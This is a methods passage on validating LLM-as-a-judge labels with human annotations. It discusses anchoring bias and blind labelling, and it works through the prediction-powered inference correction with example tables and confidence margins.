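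The models agree on 72 of the 80 blocks, with a kappa of 0.63, which implies that each gave one of the labels to roughly five in six blocks. They must therefore disagree with the tests on at least about a third of the blocks. The human labels are supposed to show whether the tests are a good measure. If the authors mostly approve the models' labels, the study will present a comparison of the tests with two language models as a comparison with people.

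Agreement between the authors would be a poor check for errors in the suggested labels, because both authors see the same suggestions. If both approved all 72 labels that the models agreed on, they would agree on at least 90% of the blocks. Even if they disagreed on the other eight blocks, their kappa could match the models' 0.63. The plan calls for a larger sample and a third annotator only if kappa falls below 0.6.

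Goel and colleagues mention this danger and plan to report the models' labels, the final labels and the share of overrides separately. A low share of overrides could mean that the models were right or that the authors deferred to them. Hiding the models' labels for a random half of the blocks would separate the two explanations. If people agree with the models much more often when they can see the labels, the difference is due to anchoring.

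It is safer to show the model's label only after the person has chosen one, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does and as OpenAI's engineers did in the SWE-Bench Pro audit. This saves less time, but the person can still notice something they overlooked when they see the model's label. When the aim is to validate a judge, people don't need to see its labels at all. For *Edit Recommendation* (2026), an annotator decided whether 100 predicted edit requests would lead to the same edit as the real ones. The judge's answers were hidden, so they could not anchor the annotator. The annotator and the judge agreed on 93 of the 100 (kappa 0.86).

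### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Researchers don't have to choose between a small set of human labels and a large set of machine labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), combines them. It works like the earlier example of quick and thorough readers, with a model as the quick reader and people checking a small random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the estimate as

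θ̂ = *p̂* − (1/*m*) Σⱼ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ).

Here *p̂* is the share of the large sample that the model accepts and *m* is the number of edits in the small sample. For each edit *j* in the small sample, *Ŷ*ⱼ is 1 if the model accepts it and 0 if not, and *Y*ⱼ is the human label, coded the same way.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of 4,000 edits, and the labels for a separate random sample of 200 are as follows:

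| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 136 | 26 |
| Model: incorrect | 4 | 34 |

The model accepts 162 of the 200 edits and people accept 140, so the model's acceptance rate is 22/200 = 11 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 80% − 11% = 69%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. With *n* edits in the large sample, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *v*/*m*),

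where *v* is the variance of the differences *Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ. The model and the people differ on 30 of the 200 edits, so *v* = 30/200 − 0.11² = 0.138.

| Labels used | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, 4,000 edits | 80% | ±1.2 points |
| People only, 200 edits | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Both | 69% | ±5.3 points |

The model's labels alone give a precise estimate that is about ten points too high. People alone would need about 290 labels to match the combined margin, so the model's 4,000 labels add as much precision as about 90 human ones. If the model disagreed with people on only 10 of the 200 edits, and eight of those were edits it wrongly accepted, its labels would add as much as more than 500 human ones.

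A weak judge does not make the estimate more precise. Google's judge accepted 285 (57%) of 504 test-passing patches. On the 115 that people had also labelled, the judge accepted 63 and people accepted 44. Correcting for that gap puts the share of valid patches at about 40%, with a margin of nine points. The 115 human labels alone give 38% with the same margin. Both margins are rough because patches for the same bug resemble each other. PPI++, a refined version of this correction, gives the judge less weight in such cases, so with enough data it should do no worse than the human labels alone.

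The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but it depends heavily on the human labels. People have to label a random sample of the same edits, not just the ones that looked suspicious, unless the calculation adjusts for how the edits were chosen. The model must label the edits in that sample the same way it labels the rest. Above all, the method treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot fix errors in them, however large the sample.

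Anchoring is especially harmful here because it can make the estimate less accurate while making it look more certain. If the people in the example had seen the model's labels and kept half of those they would otherwise have changed, the differences would have shrunk from 26 and 4 to 13 and 2. The estimate would have become 74.5%, with a margin of only 3.9 points.

Small samples also cause problems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that the method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels, and sets a minimum of 15. Even several hundred may not be enough for rare categories. For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), one researcher labelled 480 proposed code changes without seeing the models' labels, and used those labels to correct a much larger machine-labelled set. In a simulation,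 the 95% intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time for types of change and 90% for reasons for rejection. This was mainly because some categories were rare, and edits that break behaviour can be just as rare.

Human labels remain useful when the model changes, because they can be compared with the new model's labels for the same edits. *OLAF* (2025) advises researchers to keep 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled, and to rerun the model on them whenever its version, prompt or settings change.
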